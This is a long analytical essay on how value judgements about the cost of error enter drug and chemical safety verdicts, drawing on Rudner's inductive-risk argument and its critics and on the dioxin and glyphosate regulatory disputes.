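Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 new drugs of a certain type are safe. A test passes 97 per cent of the safe drugs and 12 per cent of the unsafe ones, so 776 safe drugs and 24 unsafe ones pass. The probability that a drug that has passed is safe is therefore 776/800, or 0.97. Two evaluators agree on all of this and on how many patients each kind of error would harm. The first considers a missed hazard 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so she accepts a drug only if the probability that it is safe is above 9/10, or 0.90, and she accepts this one. The second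 considers a missed hazard 99 times as bad, so his threshold is 99/100, or 0.99, and he rejects the drug.

Neither evaluator has made a mistake about the evidence. If they applied their policies to all 800 drugs that pass the test, accepting would let 24 unsafe drugs through, and refusing would keep 776 safe ones from patients. The first evaluator considers a missed hazard 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so 24 missed hazards are as bad as 216 false alarms, and accepting is better than causing 776. The second considers a missed hazard 99 times as bad, so the same 24 are as bad as 2,376 false alarms, and refusing is better. The verdict changes when a missed hazard is considered about 32 times as bad as a false alarm (776 divided by 24). The test results cannot show whether 9 or 99 is closer to the right ratio, because the ratio expresses a view of how harm from a bad drug compares with the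 loss of a good one. Rudner thought that scientists would eventually need a science of ethics to make such choices well, and he did not expect anyone to get it properly started for generations.

### What the formula assumes

The threshold is still M/(M + F) when correct verdicts have non-zero value. Dressel derives a general threshold for scientific decisions from the value of all four outcomes. When it is applied to a safety claim, M is the value of refusing an unsafe product minus the value of accepting it, and F is the value of accepting a safe product minus the value of refusing it.

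A more serious simplification is that the evaluator has only two options, when in reality she can often order another study. A study certain to settle the question would be worth ordering whenever it cost less than the expected cost of her best verdict without it. Measured in false alarms, that expected cost is 0.27 for the first evaluator (0.03 × 9) and 0.97 for the second. If the study cost half as much as a false alarm, counting the delay, the first evaluator would approve the drug at once and the second would order the study. So people who weigh the errors differently can also disagree about when to stop testing.

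The formula also needs a single figure for p. Dressel cites Wendy Parker's point that one must know a great deal to justify a probability of 0.38 rather than 0.37 or 0.39. If the evidence supports only a range from 0.94 to 0.98, evaluators with thresholds of 0.90 and 0.99 can still decide, but one with a threshold of 0.95 cannot.

The formula also puts deaths, lost treatments and lost income on one scale, and it does not account for the fact that missed hazards and false alarms often harm different people. It treats "unsafe" as a single condition, although one unsafe drug may cause rashes and another may kill. It minimises expected cost, which Dressel grants is not the only reasonable policy. Someone who thinks a regulator should take special care to avoid catastrophes, even at a higher expected cost, would want a different rule.

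Finally, errors do harm only if people act on the verdict. If a regulator ignored half of all approvals and half of all refusals, the harm from both kinds of error would halve and the threshold would stay the same. If the regulator followed every approval but re-examined every refusal, false alarms would do less harm and the threshold should rise.

An evaluator who drops any of these assumptions needs a more complicated rule, but she still has to compare the two errors to apply it.

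### Whether scientists accept hypotheses at all

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disputed Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He held that "the activity proper to the scientist is the assignment of probabilities" (quoted in Henschen, 2021, *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*). The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held a similar view. Hempel also held it at one time, and made much the same objection in his 1949 review of Churchman's book.

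An example that Henschen adapts from Jeffrey shows the appeal of reporting a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a claim. A laboratory thinks it 95 per cent probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for an experiment on mice, but it is far too low for injecting children. If the laboratory announces only that the vaccine is free of active virus, or that it isn't, it will serve one of its customers badly. If it reports the probability, each customer can apply a threshold that suits the use.

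Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists can assign probabilities to hypotheses without accepting any. He replied that a scientist who concludes that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and must decide whether the evidence for that is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that assigning a probability to a hypothesis is not the same as accepting a second hypothesis about its probability. Douglas thinks Jeffrey's answer leads to an endless series, because the figure of 0.95 would itself be only probable and would need another probability, and so on.

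Henschen argues that in practice the series of probability assignments is short. He imagines a study in which 25 of 100 rats exposed to dioxin develop tumours, compared with 15 of 100 controls. The researchers assign a probability to the hypothesis that dioxin has no effect. They assign a second to the statistical assumptions behind that figure, and a third to other assumptions, such as that the pathologists read the tissue samples correctly. They stop there, and nothing obliges them to go further.

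Rudner's reply does not work as he stated it. A person can be 95 per cent confident that it will rain without forming an opinion about the probability of rain, just as she can be frightened without concluding that she is. If probabilities are degrees of confidence, she can have one without making a further decision.

But to calculate and report a figure, a safety assessor has to treat some things as settled, such as that the technicians gave the right doses or that a study with missing records should be left out. Henschen's series ends because researchers stop at these assumptions and rely on them, even though they could be wrong. Many of these assumptions are so well supported that they would meet any sensible threshold, so values make no difference to whether they are accepted. Where the support is weaker, Rudner's point applies on a smaller scale, and Douglas has extended it to choices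 of data and methods.

Even if Jeffrey is entirely right about scientists, a regulator who receives the figure of 0.95 still has to release the vaccine or hold it back. Jeffrey's objection would defeat Rudner's conclusion that scientists must make value judgements, but it would leave the judgement to the regulator rather than show that anyone can accept a safety claim without one.

### Believing a product safe and clearing it for use

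Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses but denied that the moral consequences of error have to set the threshold. Audi (1982), in *Philosophy Of Science On The Moral Neutrality Of Scientific Acceptance*, explains and largely defends Levi's position. On this view, a person can accept a hypothesis without any practical aim. Someone who wants only to believe truths and avoid falsehoods still needs a standard of evidence, but she can take it from the rules of scientific inference. Levi held that a scientist committed to those rules need not make any further value judgements.

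In a significance test, the researcher has to trade false positives against false negatives. Levi's answer to this difficulty, as Henschen reports it, was that a researcher with a non-significant result should suspend judgement instead of accepting that there is no effect. If an effect does exist, she has not made a mistake, because she has not concluded anything. The significance level then measures only how cautious she is in her search for truth. Henschen adds a non-moral reason for caution, which is that other researchers will build on an announced discovery and would be misled by a false one. He thinks this, together with technical considerations, explains the very strict standard that physicists applied to the Higgs boson.

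If a toxicologist follows Levi's rule when testing the hypothesis that a chemical is harmless, she can conclude that it is harmful or conclude nothing, but she can never conclude that it is safe. She could avoid this by testing whether the harm exceeds some limit and accepting the chemical if the data rule that out. But then somebody has to choose the limit, which means deciding how much harm is tolerable.

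Audi also distinguishes whether a hypothesis is scientifically acceptable from whether it is reasonable to act on it. A scientist may accept that a drug is not toxic but still intend to test it further and decline to support its general use. As Audi puts it, "One may embrace before one is ready to trust". The scientist might decide whether to accept the hypothesis using a fixed standard that she adopted beforehand on purely epistemic grounds, such as never accepting a hypothesis with a probability below 0.99.

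It is not clear where a figure like 0.99 would come from. Audi concedes that adopting a standard involves evaluation, though not necessarily moral evaluation. His list of unsolved problems includes how to determine objectively when there is enough evidence to accept a hypothesis. Even a person who cares only about truth has to decide how many false beliefs she will risk to gain a given number of true ones. She could use the threshold formula for this, with M and F standing for damage to her stock of beliefs. Levi and Audi may well be right that she would not be making a moral judgement, but she would be setting the threshold without considering patients.

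Thresholds also seem to fit decisions better than beliefs. Audi describes a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets. Anyone who believes every claim with a probability of at least 0.999 will believe that each ticket will lose, and also that one of them will win. Suppose a regulator clears 1,000 food additives, each of which is safe with a probability of 0.999. On average, one of them will be unsafe. The regulator can consistently decide, case by case, that the remaining risk is worth taking, but he would struggle to defend a claim to believe that every one of the additives was safe.

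The main reply to Levi starts from the public authority of science. A private belief that a sweetener is harmless does not hurt anyone, but when JECFA reaffirmed the limit for aspartame, it could expect governments and manufacturers to rely on that limit, because the committee exists to give advice that others will rely on. Henschen reports that Douglas and Wilholt both argue that scientists share responsibility for what people do on the strength of their conclusions. Wilholt calls Levi's picture of a purely epistemic decision "exaggerated and unrealistic". Whatever a committee member privately believes, she has to weigh the foreseeable consequences of publishing the word "safe".

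Audi also discusses a case by J. C. Gaa. A scientist has learned enough about the constituents of a freshwater lake to satisfy her own curiosity. A policymaker who has to decide what to do about algae in such lakes would suffer far more from an error. Gaa argued in 1977 that if science is morally independent, the scientist has no reason to collect more evidence, and so she ought, as a scientist, to behave unethically. Audi answers that she should help if she can, but as a duty she has as a person, not as a scientist. He adds that policymakers would be badly served if scientists' moral views filtered every assessment they received.

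An assessor who requires a 0.99 probability of safety without saying so, and reports only that a drug "has not been shown to be safe", conceals from the policymaker that the drug is probably safe. Reporting the probability would solve this problem, but that is Jeffrey's solution. A critic of Rudner cannot hold both Jeffrey's view and Levi's, as Levi saw, because Jeffrey denies that scientists accept hypotheses and Levi holds that they do.

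### Too narrow or too wide

Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, uses Audi's contrast between the scientist and the person to argue that Rudner equivocates on the word "scientist". In the narrow sense, a scientist investigates nature and reports what the evidence supports, whatever it may mean for human life. In the broader sense, a scientist is also a member of society who gives advice, hires staff and disposes of laboratory waste. Norton holds that moral judgements belong only to the broader role, so Rudner showed nothing about scientists in the narrow sense.

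Norton also thinks the cases Rudner relied on are rare. Most scientific hypotheses have no obvious human consequences, and Niels Bohr could hardly have adjusted his standards of evidence in 1913 to account for his atomic model's eventual contribution to nuclear weapons. Norton observes that scientists rarely have to make moral judgements and find them difficult, unlike judges, who make them every working day.

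This is a fair criticism of an argument about all of science, but a toxicologist on a drug committee has a job more like the judge's. Norton's examples of a scientist stepping outside the narrow role are endorsing a procedure in a manual for preparing drugs and advising the heads of the Manhattan Project on the dangers of their test. Safety assessment consists largely of such endorsements and advice. One can agree with everything Norton says about the word "scientist" and still hold that a safety verdict requires a judgement about the cost of error.

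Other critics object that the argument covers too much. No empirical claim is completely certain, not even the claim that a particular rat weighs 300 grams. If accepting every empirical claim involves a value judgement, the argument seems useless for identifying which decisions need moral scrutiny.

Under the threshold formula, the verdict for any probability p changes when the ratio of M to F equals p/(1 − p). This threshold is 1.5 at p = 0.6, about 32 at p = 0.97, and about a million when the chance of error is one in a million. People who weigh the errors differently will reach different verdicts only if the threshold lies between their ratios. Hardly anyone will think that a wrong entry for a rat's weight is a million times worse than needlessly weighing the animal again, so in that case their values make no practical difference. For many drugs and food additives, the threshold falls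 well within the range of ratios that sensible people hold.

Dressel limits the argument in a similar way. He proposes that it applies when there is real uncertainty, when the scientist cannot avoid the decision, and when the decision may affect things of moral importance outside science. The rat's weight does not meet the first condition, and as far as anyone could tell in 1913, Bohr's model of the atom did not meet the last.

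### How strong the argument is

Even within those limits, critics dispute how much the argument proves. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, maintain that it adds nothing to fallibilism, the view that even well-supported scientific claims may be false. They argue that the possibility of error alone does not imply that moral values have to settle what counts as enough evidence, because scientists can give epistemic reasons for their standards. Scientists check a substantive claim by several methods and rule out rival explanations, rather than accepting it because of one significance test. Scientific disagreements tend to fade as this work goes on, but moral disagreements may not, so introducing them would make agreement harder to reach.

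Uygun Tunç and Tunç are right that fallibility is not sufficient. The argument also needs the premises that a decision has to be made before scientists agree and that a mistake would hurt someone. Scientists can often wait for a consensus, but regulators usually can't. Uygun Tunç and Tunç accept that a restricted version of the argument may hold for scientific advice on policy, and perhaps for research that scientists do in a hurry. Much of safety assessment fits one of these descriptions.

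Dressel tests Rudner's argument on its own terms by imagining an ideal scientist who puts the advancement of science first. This scientist gives a weight T to a decision's benefits for science and 1 − T to all its other benefits. Since she can set T at 1 and ignore everything outside science, Dressel concludes that Rudner did not prove that value judgements are unavoidable. He still thinks the scientist should sometimes make them. If two options are equally good for science but one is better for people, it would be wrong to choose at random. Such ties are more common than they seem, because probabilities are often given as ranges. But when one option is clearly better for science, the ideal scientist has to choose it.

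She has to choose it because Dressel designed her to put science first. A food safety committee exists to protect consumers, so nobody would expect it to set T at 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed hazard and a false alarm each do one unit of harm to science, while for the public a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed hazard does 99. With T at 1, the threshold is 0.50. Giving the public's interests a tenth of the weight raises it to about 0.92, and giving them half raises it to 0.98. Dressel would let real scientists depart from what is best for science when the benefit to others is much larger than the loss. He asks them to follow published guidelines on the weighting and to describe the decision as an ethical one.

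Henschen's conclusion is also limited. He argues that trust in the argument is "overrated" because its supporters have not refuted Jeffrey or Levi, but he defends neither of them. He disputes the claim that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements when they assess evidence, but leaves open whether they do make them. He expects the authorities who regulate dioxin to weigh the public's interests against industry's, so even in his account somebody compares the costs of error before anyone acts.

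### Wanting a product to be safe

In Rudner's argument, the consequences of error affect the threshold for accepting a claim but not p, so the argument does not allow scientists to believe whatever suits them, which is an old worry about admitting values into science. The two evaluators in the worked case agree that the figure is 0.97 but disagree about whether it is high enough. If the first had raised it to 0.995 because patients badly need the drug, she would have been mistaken, however serious the consequences of rejecting it, because the patients' need does not change what the drug does to the liver. Their need may still be a good reason to accept a greater risk.

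Likewise, the second evaluator's fear of harm does not show that the drug is dangerous. He refuses it while still thinking it 97 per cent likely to be safe, and he would mislead people if he announced that it was harmful.

Henschen worries that scientists who give up the value-free ideal will no longer be able to criticise a drug company for producing biased studies. But they can still object that a study could not have detected a particular harm, for example because it used animals that were insensitive to that harm, which is a fault however much evidence one requires before accepting that a drug is safe.

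Even if people keep values out of p, they can set a threshold so extreme that evidence no longer matters. Someone who sees no benefit in artificial sweeteners will set F at zero, and the formula then gives a threshold of 1, which no study could exceed. A manufacturer who cares nothing about harm to customers will set M at zero and accept the product on almost any evidence. Dressel points out that in such cases values dictate the verdict even though they have only set the threshold, and he wants people to present these decisions as moral ones. A government that would ban a sweetener whatever the studies found should say so rather than describe the ban as a finding about safety.

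## How evaluators reach opposite verdicts from the same data

The two drug evaluators in the worked example disagreed only about how much evidence to demand. In real disputes, evaluators often disagree at an earlier stage, about what the tissue samples and tumour counts mean, as they did over dioxin and later over the weedkiller glyphosate.

### Three readings of the same slides

In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first long-term cancer study of dioxin. They gave rats 1, 10 or 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day for two years, then mounted tissue on slides. The slides of the female rats' livers became central to dioxin regulation. Douglas reports that pathologists have read them at least three times, with different results.

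Dow's own team did the 1978 reading of the rat livers, and Robert Squire did another for the EPA in 1980. In 1990 the paper industry, whose mills released dioxins, asked for a third, and a contractor assembled seven pathologists to do it. They found liver cancer in two control rats, one rat on the lowest dose and nine on the middle dose. Toxicologists had revised the categories for abnormal rat livers a few years earlier to make such readings clearer, but the seven still could not readily agree. They voted, and reported a "consensus" whenever at least four agreed. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after this reading.

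The list of clients invites suspicion, but the different counts can't confirm it, because the categories had changed as well as the client. Douglas's point does not depend on anyone having cheated. Some slides are borderline, and a pathologist must decide how to classify them. If she counts every borderline growth as harmless, she will probably miss some cancers, and if she counts them all as cancers, she will probably raise some false alarms.

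Hiding from the pathologist which rats received dioxin could not fully solve this problem. Douglas supports blinding where it works, because the pathologist's habits then affect treated and control animals alike, and the difference between the groups stays roughly the same. But dioxin poisons the liver at the two higher doses, and a pathologist can see the damage under the microscope. Most of the borderline growths were also in those groups, so a pathologist who tended to call such growths harmless would have known that she was making dioxin look safer.

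She could also have reported the borderline slides separately and left the regulator to decide how to count them. This would have been better than a majority vote. She would still have had to judge which slides were borderline, but much less would have depended on that judgement.

### A threshold or a straight line

Even with the counts settled, a regulator needs to know what happens at doses far below those the rats received. Toxicologists draw on two traditions. One goes back to the Renaissance physician Paracelsus, who held that the dose makes the poison, so every poison has a threshold below which it does no harm. The other comes from radiation research in the 1960s. One particle can damage a cell, and one damaged cell can grow into a tumour, so no dose is entirely safe, although a small one is unlikely to do harm. US agencies treat DNA-damaging chemicals like radiation, and assume that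 the risk falls in a straight line from the tested doses to zero.

Dioxin doesn't fit neatly into either tradition. It does not seem to damage DNA directly, but it strongly promotes the growth of cells that are already cancerous. In all three readings of Kociba's slides, rats given 10 or 100 nanograms had significantly more liver tumours than the controls, but rats given 1 nanogram did not.

Someone who believes in a threshold can argue that dioxin causes liver cancer only at doses that poison the liver. In the counts that Douglas discusses, eight of the nine cancerous livers at the middle dose showed acute poisoning, as did every cancerous liver at the highest dose, but none at the lowest dose or among the controls did. A poisoned liver has to replace its dead cells quickly, which could have produced the tumours. A critic can reply that the poisoning and the cancer merely occurred together,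 since dioxin also promotes tumours in other organs. And since 50 rats at each dose are too few to reveal a small increase in cancer, the apparent threshold may be only the limit of what the study could detect.

The choice matters a great deal, as a rough calculation shows. Nine cancers among 50 rats is a risk of 0.18 at 10 nanograms, ignoring the few cancers that rats develop anyway. A straight line down to zero gives 0.018 per nanogram. US regulators accepted a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, so the acceptable daily dose would be

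0.000001 / 0.018 ≈ 0.00006 nanograms per kilogram

A regulator who assumes a threshold could start from 1 nanogram, the dose at which the rats did no worse than the controls, and divide it by the customary safety factor of 100. The resulting limit of 0.01 nanograms is about 180 times the limit calculated without a threshold. Douglas reports a similar gap in practice, with countries that assumed a threshold setting limits about 100 times higher than countries, such as the US, that did not.

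In this calculation, the effect of the cancer count depends on the method used to set the limit. If the pathologists had counted 18 cancers at the middle dose instead of nine, the straight-line limit would have halved. The threshold limit would not have changed, as long as the lowest-dose group still did no worse than the controls.

### Errors before the verdict

Rudner placed the value judgement at the point where a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists take inductive risks earlier, within what most people would call the science: when they choose a method (such as a significance level), characterise the data (as the pathologists did) and interpret the results (as in the argument about thresholds). She holds that if they can foresee that a mistake at any of these points would hurt people, they ought to take that harm into account.

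If she is right, leaving values to the policymaker, as Jeffrey and McMullin wanted, is harder. A minister who reads that nine rats had cancer can decide how much cancer is tolerable, but can't reconsider the borderline slides, because nobody has mentioned them.

Douglas's claim is about what scientists ought to consider, and she limits it, much as Dressel does, to choices that are really uncertain and that matter outside science. The dioxin case makes it plausible that scientists faced choices that the evidence did not settle and that had foreseeable effects on the public. It does not show whether any of the pathologists was thinking about public health, or about paper mills, when he called a growth malignant.

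### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient of Roundup, is the most widely used herbicide in the world. In March 2015 IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", its second highest category. It cited limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence that glyphosate might cause cancer by damaging genes and by causing oxidative stress, a chemical imbalance that can injure cells. In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), working from a draft by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

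Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, who worked on the European assessment, give the fullest defence of its verdict in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (2017). The verdict's scientific critics included several members of IARC's working group. Both sides had ties to outside interests. Manufacturers had paid for most of the animal studies, and some of the critics were advising a law firm involved in glyphosate litigation.

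The two bodies may have reached opposite verdicts because they asked different questions, included different studies, weighed those studies by different rules, or required different amounts of evidence.

### The question asked

The two verdicts on aspartame were compatible because IARC was assessing hazard and JECFA was assessing risk. On glyphosate, IARC and EFSA contradict each other about whether it is a cancer hazard. People often attribute this dispute to the same difference between hazard and risk, but EFSA's statement about cancer concerned hazard, although it went on to estimate exposure and risk.

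IARC treated glyphosate and the products that contain it as a single agent, while EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and left regulators to assess each product according to its ingredients. Those products contain other chemicals, some of which may be more toxic to people than glyphosate is, so a weedkiller could be dangerous even if its active ingredient is not. Tarazona and colleagues accept that some of the products might damage genes.

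Whether the mixtures are more harmful than pure glyphosate is a factual question, but the choice of which to assess is practical and depends on whom the assessment is for. A regulator who may have to ban an ingredient needs to know which ingredient does the damage, while a farmer wants to know about the mixture he sprays. Neither body was wrong to ask its own question. However, this difference cannot explain the whole dispute, because the two bodies also disagreed about the main animal studies, which tested glyphosate alone.

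### The studies admitted

IARC uses only publicly available evidence. Manufacturers own most of the animal cancer studies of glyphosate, which they carried out to satisfy regulators, so IARC relied on summaries published by other agencies, the latest from 2004. EFSA had the original reports and five further studies that it considered valid, two in mice and three in rats. Tarazona and colleagues suggest that this additional evidence helps explain the different conclusions.

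Each body has a good reason for its rule. IARC's rule lets any scientist check its work. The European rule prevents an assessor from ignoring a sound study just because a company has not published it. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA, 2022), which classifies chemicals for the EU, noted that the law requires it to examine all the relevant information available. Critics objected that outsiders could not verify conclusions drawn from confidential data. *The need for independent research on the health effects of glyphosate-based herbicides* adds that some of the European reviewers did not disclose their names or financial interests.

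It is a fact that the bodies had read different material, but the rules that led to this rest partly on value judgements. They trade completeness against openness, and people value openness for political reasons as well as because it exposes errors.

The three additional rat studies made glyphosate look safer, since none showed a significant increase in tumours. The mouse studies are less reassuring. The following counts for male mice come from Tarazona and colleagues. Each group had about 50 animals, and the counts run from the control group to the highest dose.

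| Study | Daily dose (mg/kg) | Kidney tumours | Malignant lymphoma | Haemangiosarcoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 0, 157, 814, 4,841 | 1, 0, 1, 3 | 2, 5, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1993 | 0, 100, 300, 1,000 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 1, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| 1997 | 0, 165, 838, 4,348 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| 2009 | 0, 71, 234, 810 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |

IARC had the 1983 and 1993 studies, and relied on the upward trends in kidney tumours in the first and in haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, in the second. The European assessors also had studies from 1997 and 2009, in which they found another four significant trends. The 1997 study showed trends in kidney tumours, haemangiosarcoma and lymphoma, and the 2009 study showed one in lymphoma. If IARC had seen these studies and applied its own rules, its case would probably have been stronger, so the additional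 evidence alone can't explain the opposite verdicts.

### The rules for weighing them

In the 1993 study, four of the 50 mice on the highest dose developed haemangiosarcoma, and none of the other 150 did. A pairwise test compares the highest-dose group with the controls alone. Calculated in the same way as for the toxicologist's 50 exposed rats, the probability that all four tumours would fall by chance among the 50 dosed mice, out of those 100, is

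C(50,4) / C(100,4) ≈ 0.059

which misses the conventional 0.05. A trend test asks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, and it uses all four groups. The probability that all four tumours would fall in the highest-dose group, out of 200 mice, is

C(50,4) / C(200,4) ≈ 0.004

which is highly significant. The same four mice are thus evidence of cancer on one test and not on the other.

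IARC gave weight to the trends. The European assessors weighed them against the absence of any significant pairwise comparison. The critics replied that trend tests are more powerful, especially for rare tumours, and that official guidelines recommend them.

The critics have the better argument on this point. Suppose a chemical gives a tumour to 10 per cent of mice at the highest dose, and no other mice get it. With four groups of 50 mice and a two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the chemical prevents tumours, a pairwise comparison needs six affected mice to reach significance, while a trend test needs three. The pairwise test would miss the hazard about 62 per cent of the time and the trend test about 11 per cent, although both keep the false-positive rate at 5 per cent or less. The pairwise test does worse because it leaves out the two middle groups.

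But trend tests can also overstate weak evidence. The trends in kidney tumours and haemangiosarcoma in 1997 rest on two mice each. The probability that two tumours would both fall in the highest-dose group by chance is about 0.06, so neither trend would be significant under an exact test, although both are under the usual approximate test.

ECHA reached the same conclusion as EFSA in 2017 and again in 2022. Before the 2022 decision, it heard from Christopher Portier, a statistician who had advised IARC's working group, and from the Health and Environment Alliance, a campaign group. The alliance found it "incomprehensible" that the assessors used two-sided tests, since nobody thinks glyphosate prevents cancer. ECHA answered that the original studies' protocols had specified two-sided tests, that official guidance permits either, and that the assessors had also reported the one-sided results.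 Following the protocols is sound because it prevents anyone from choosing the test after seeing the tumour data.

The European assessors make a stronger case when they ask whether the studies agree with one another. If glyphosate caused haemangiosarcoma at 1,000 milligrams, one would expect it at 4,841 too, but none of the 49 mice on that dose in 1983 had it. Five of 51 mice on 810 milligrams had lymphoma in 2009, compared with none of 50 on 838 milligrams in 1997. The assessors also had to allow for chance, since checking many types of tumour in both sexes across a dozen studies will produce some significant trends even if the chemical has no effect. ECHA cites a 2020 reanalysis of ten of the rodent studies that found more downward trends than upward ones, but notes that one author had testified for Monsanto.

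A related dispute concerns historical controls, meaning untreated animals from earlier experiments. The four haemangiosarcomas in the 1993 study were within the range the laboratory had previously seen in untreated mice, so the European assessors thought they might be due to chance. Both sides agree that the control animals in the same experiment are the best comparison. The critics objected that the only historical data the German draft cited came from the wrong years or the wrong strain of mouse for most of these studies. Tarazona and colleagues say they used a laboratory's own records where the study reports supplied them. Which records match which study is a factual question that open archives could largely settle.

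The assessors also discounted tumours at very high doses. The tumours in the 1983 and 1997 studies appeared above 4,000 milligrams, although the recommended maximum for such studies is 1,000, and Tarazona and colleagues report damage to the liver, bladder and gut. Poisoned tissue can form tumours simply because it is regenerating, an argument that defenders of a threshold also made about dioxin. The critics replied that the mice had lost only a little weight, and that nobody had shown that regenerating tissue caused the tumours. In any case, excessive doses cannot explain the haemangiosarcomas at 1,000 milligrams or the lymphomas at 810.

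The two bodies had the same studies of people, and most of the argument was about non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Several case-control studies, in which researchers ask patients and healthy people about their past exposure, had found an association with glyphosate. The one cohort study, which followed American pesticide users, had not. EFSA's experts gave more weight to the cohort study, partly because it does not depend on patients' memories. Critics pointed out that it included only 92 cases, compared with 650 in a pooled case-control analysis, and had followed people for a median of less than seven years, which may be too short for a cancer to appear. Its estimate of relative risk was 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.9, so the result was compatible with either no effect or a near doubling of risk.

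As in the dispute over bisphenol A, the two sides also disagreed about the standardised studies that companies submit to regulators. On gene damage, the European assessors relied mainly on tests in live mammals, nearly all of which were negative except at near-lethal doses. IARC also considered evidence from other animals, human cells and people exposed to spraying. The critics objected to giving published academic work less weight simply because it did not follow the official guidelines.

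Most of these differences are methodological, and each side can defend its rules without mentioning effects on anyone's health or income. But the rules affect which errors are likely. An assessor who requires a significant trend, a significant pairwise difference, agreement between studies and a result outside the historical range will raise fewer false alarms but miss more hazards than one who requires only the trend.

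### The evidential threshold

The two systems describe evidence in very similar terms, and both call evidence in humans "limited" when a causal explanation is credible but chance, bias or confounding (the influence of some other cause) remains a reasonable possibility. IARC thought the lymphoma studies met this description. Most of EFSA's experts called the evidence "very limited", which is not a grade on the scale, and considered it insufficient for classification. The critics thought the German draft had applied a stricter standard without saying so. It had found no unequivocal evidence of a clear and strong association, but only "sufficient" evidence needs to be close to that strong.

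The EU also has a category for "suspected" carcinogens, which requires less evidence than IARC's "probably carcinogenic". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Glyphosate ECHA classification* (2022) criticises ECHA for not placing glyphosate even in this category. It quotes the toxicologist Peter Clausing, a member of a coalition that wants glyphosate banned, who accused ECHA of scientific misconduct for dismissing tumour findings in five mouse and seven rat studies. ECHA replied that it had not dismissed the tumours but had analysed each type and concluded that glyphosate was not the cause. Clausing and ECHA were describing the same decision, and which description seems fair depends largely on whether one accepts ECHA's rules.

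Demanding more evidence would be a difference in values, and EU assessors may have had a reason to demand it. IARC's classifications have no legal force, whereas EU law normally forbids the use of a pesticide classed as a known or presumed carcinogen. A false alarm from the EU would therefore have harmed European farmers more directly than one from IARC. By the threshold formula, an assessor who gave weight to that harm would have wanted stronger evidence of cancer before classifying glyphosate, unless she gave even more weight to the cancers she might miss.

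ECHA denies reasoning this way. It says its committee considers only the properties of the substance, not the consequences of classification under other laws. Levi would have approved of this approach, but the committee still applies a threshold, which it takes instead from the wording of a regulation and its own habits.

Some evidence suggests that the EU is not generally more reluctant to classify than IARC. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both had assessed. The verdicts were equivalent for about half of them, the EU's was stricter for 14, and IARC's was stricter for 11. However, IARC reached eight of its 11 stricter verdicts in its recent reviews, which could mean that its standards have changed or that it had newer evidence.

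### The dispute since 2015

The European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for five years in 2017. It renewed it again in 2023, until December 2033, after ECHA's second review and a risk assessment in which EFSA found no critical concerns.

In June 2025 researchers at the Ramazzini Institute in Italy reopened the question when they reported that glyphosate had caused leukaemia and several other cancers in rats. According to G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei*, they gave 1,020 rats glyphosate or one of two commercial weedkillers, from before birth to the age of two. The doses were 0.5, 5 and 50 milligrams per kilogram a day, the lowest being the EU's acceptable daily intake for people. If the finding is right, critics cannot dismiss it by arguing that the doses were excessive or that the study ignored commercial products.

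The European agencies obtained the raw data and questioned the researchers in December 2025. EFSA's *1st Working Group meeting on Global Glyphosate Study* (2026) records the exchange. The pathologists had known which rats had received glyphosate, which the institute defended by citing US guidance that a pathologist needs to compare dosed animals with controls. The pathologists had also diagnosed leukaemia from the appearance of the tissue alone, without blood tests or the antibody stains they used for lymphoma. The researchers had compared their rare tumours with historical controls from American studies that used other designs and other routes of exposure, and the regulators asked whether this had made the tumours look more significant. In 2015 critics had attacked European regulators for using ill-matched historical controls to discount tumours.

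The institute replied that it had designed an innovative study, not a regulatory test, to detect effects that the official guidelines miss. That is a good reason to run such a study, but it doesn't answer the question about the leukaemia diagnoses. In September 2026 ECHA's committee concluded that the study did not change its earlier decision. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the committee would publish its reasons within a few months. EFSA's separate conclusion about risk is due in 2027.

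In late 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a much-cited review from 2000 that had found Roundup safe for people, over concerns that employees of Monsanto, the manufacturer, had helped to write it without acknowledgement. The retraction discredits a summary of the experiments and leaves the mouse counts unchanged, but it gives readers more reason to ask for the original data.

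The US EPA found no cancer risk of concern from glyphosate in 2017 and planned to finish a new assessment by the end of 2026. National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026) reports that this assessment will cover both glyphosate and commercial formulations, which would bring the question the EPA is assessing closer to IARC's. In November 2026 a US health research institute published three documents on glyphosate, which campaigners for restrictions welcomed as new data. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, argues that the documents contain no new data.

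Courts have mostly ruled on matters other than whether glyphosate causes cancer. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided 7–2 that users of Roundup cannot sue its owner, Bayer, under state law for failing to print a cancer warning. *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht* (Maurin, 2026) notes that the case was about who has authority over labels, not about whether glyphosate causes cancer. In November a Missouri court approved a $7.25 billion settlement (Aidala, 2026, *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement*). A company may settle because it expects to lose or because trials are expensive, so the sum is poor evidence about the chemical.

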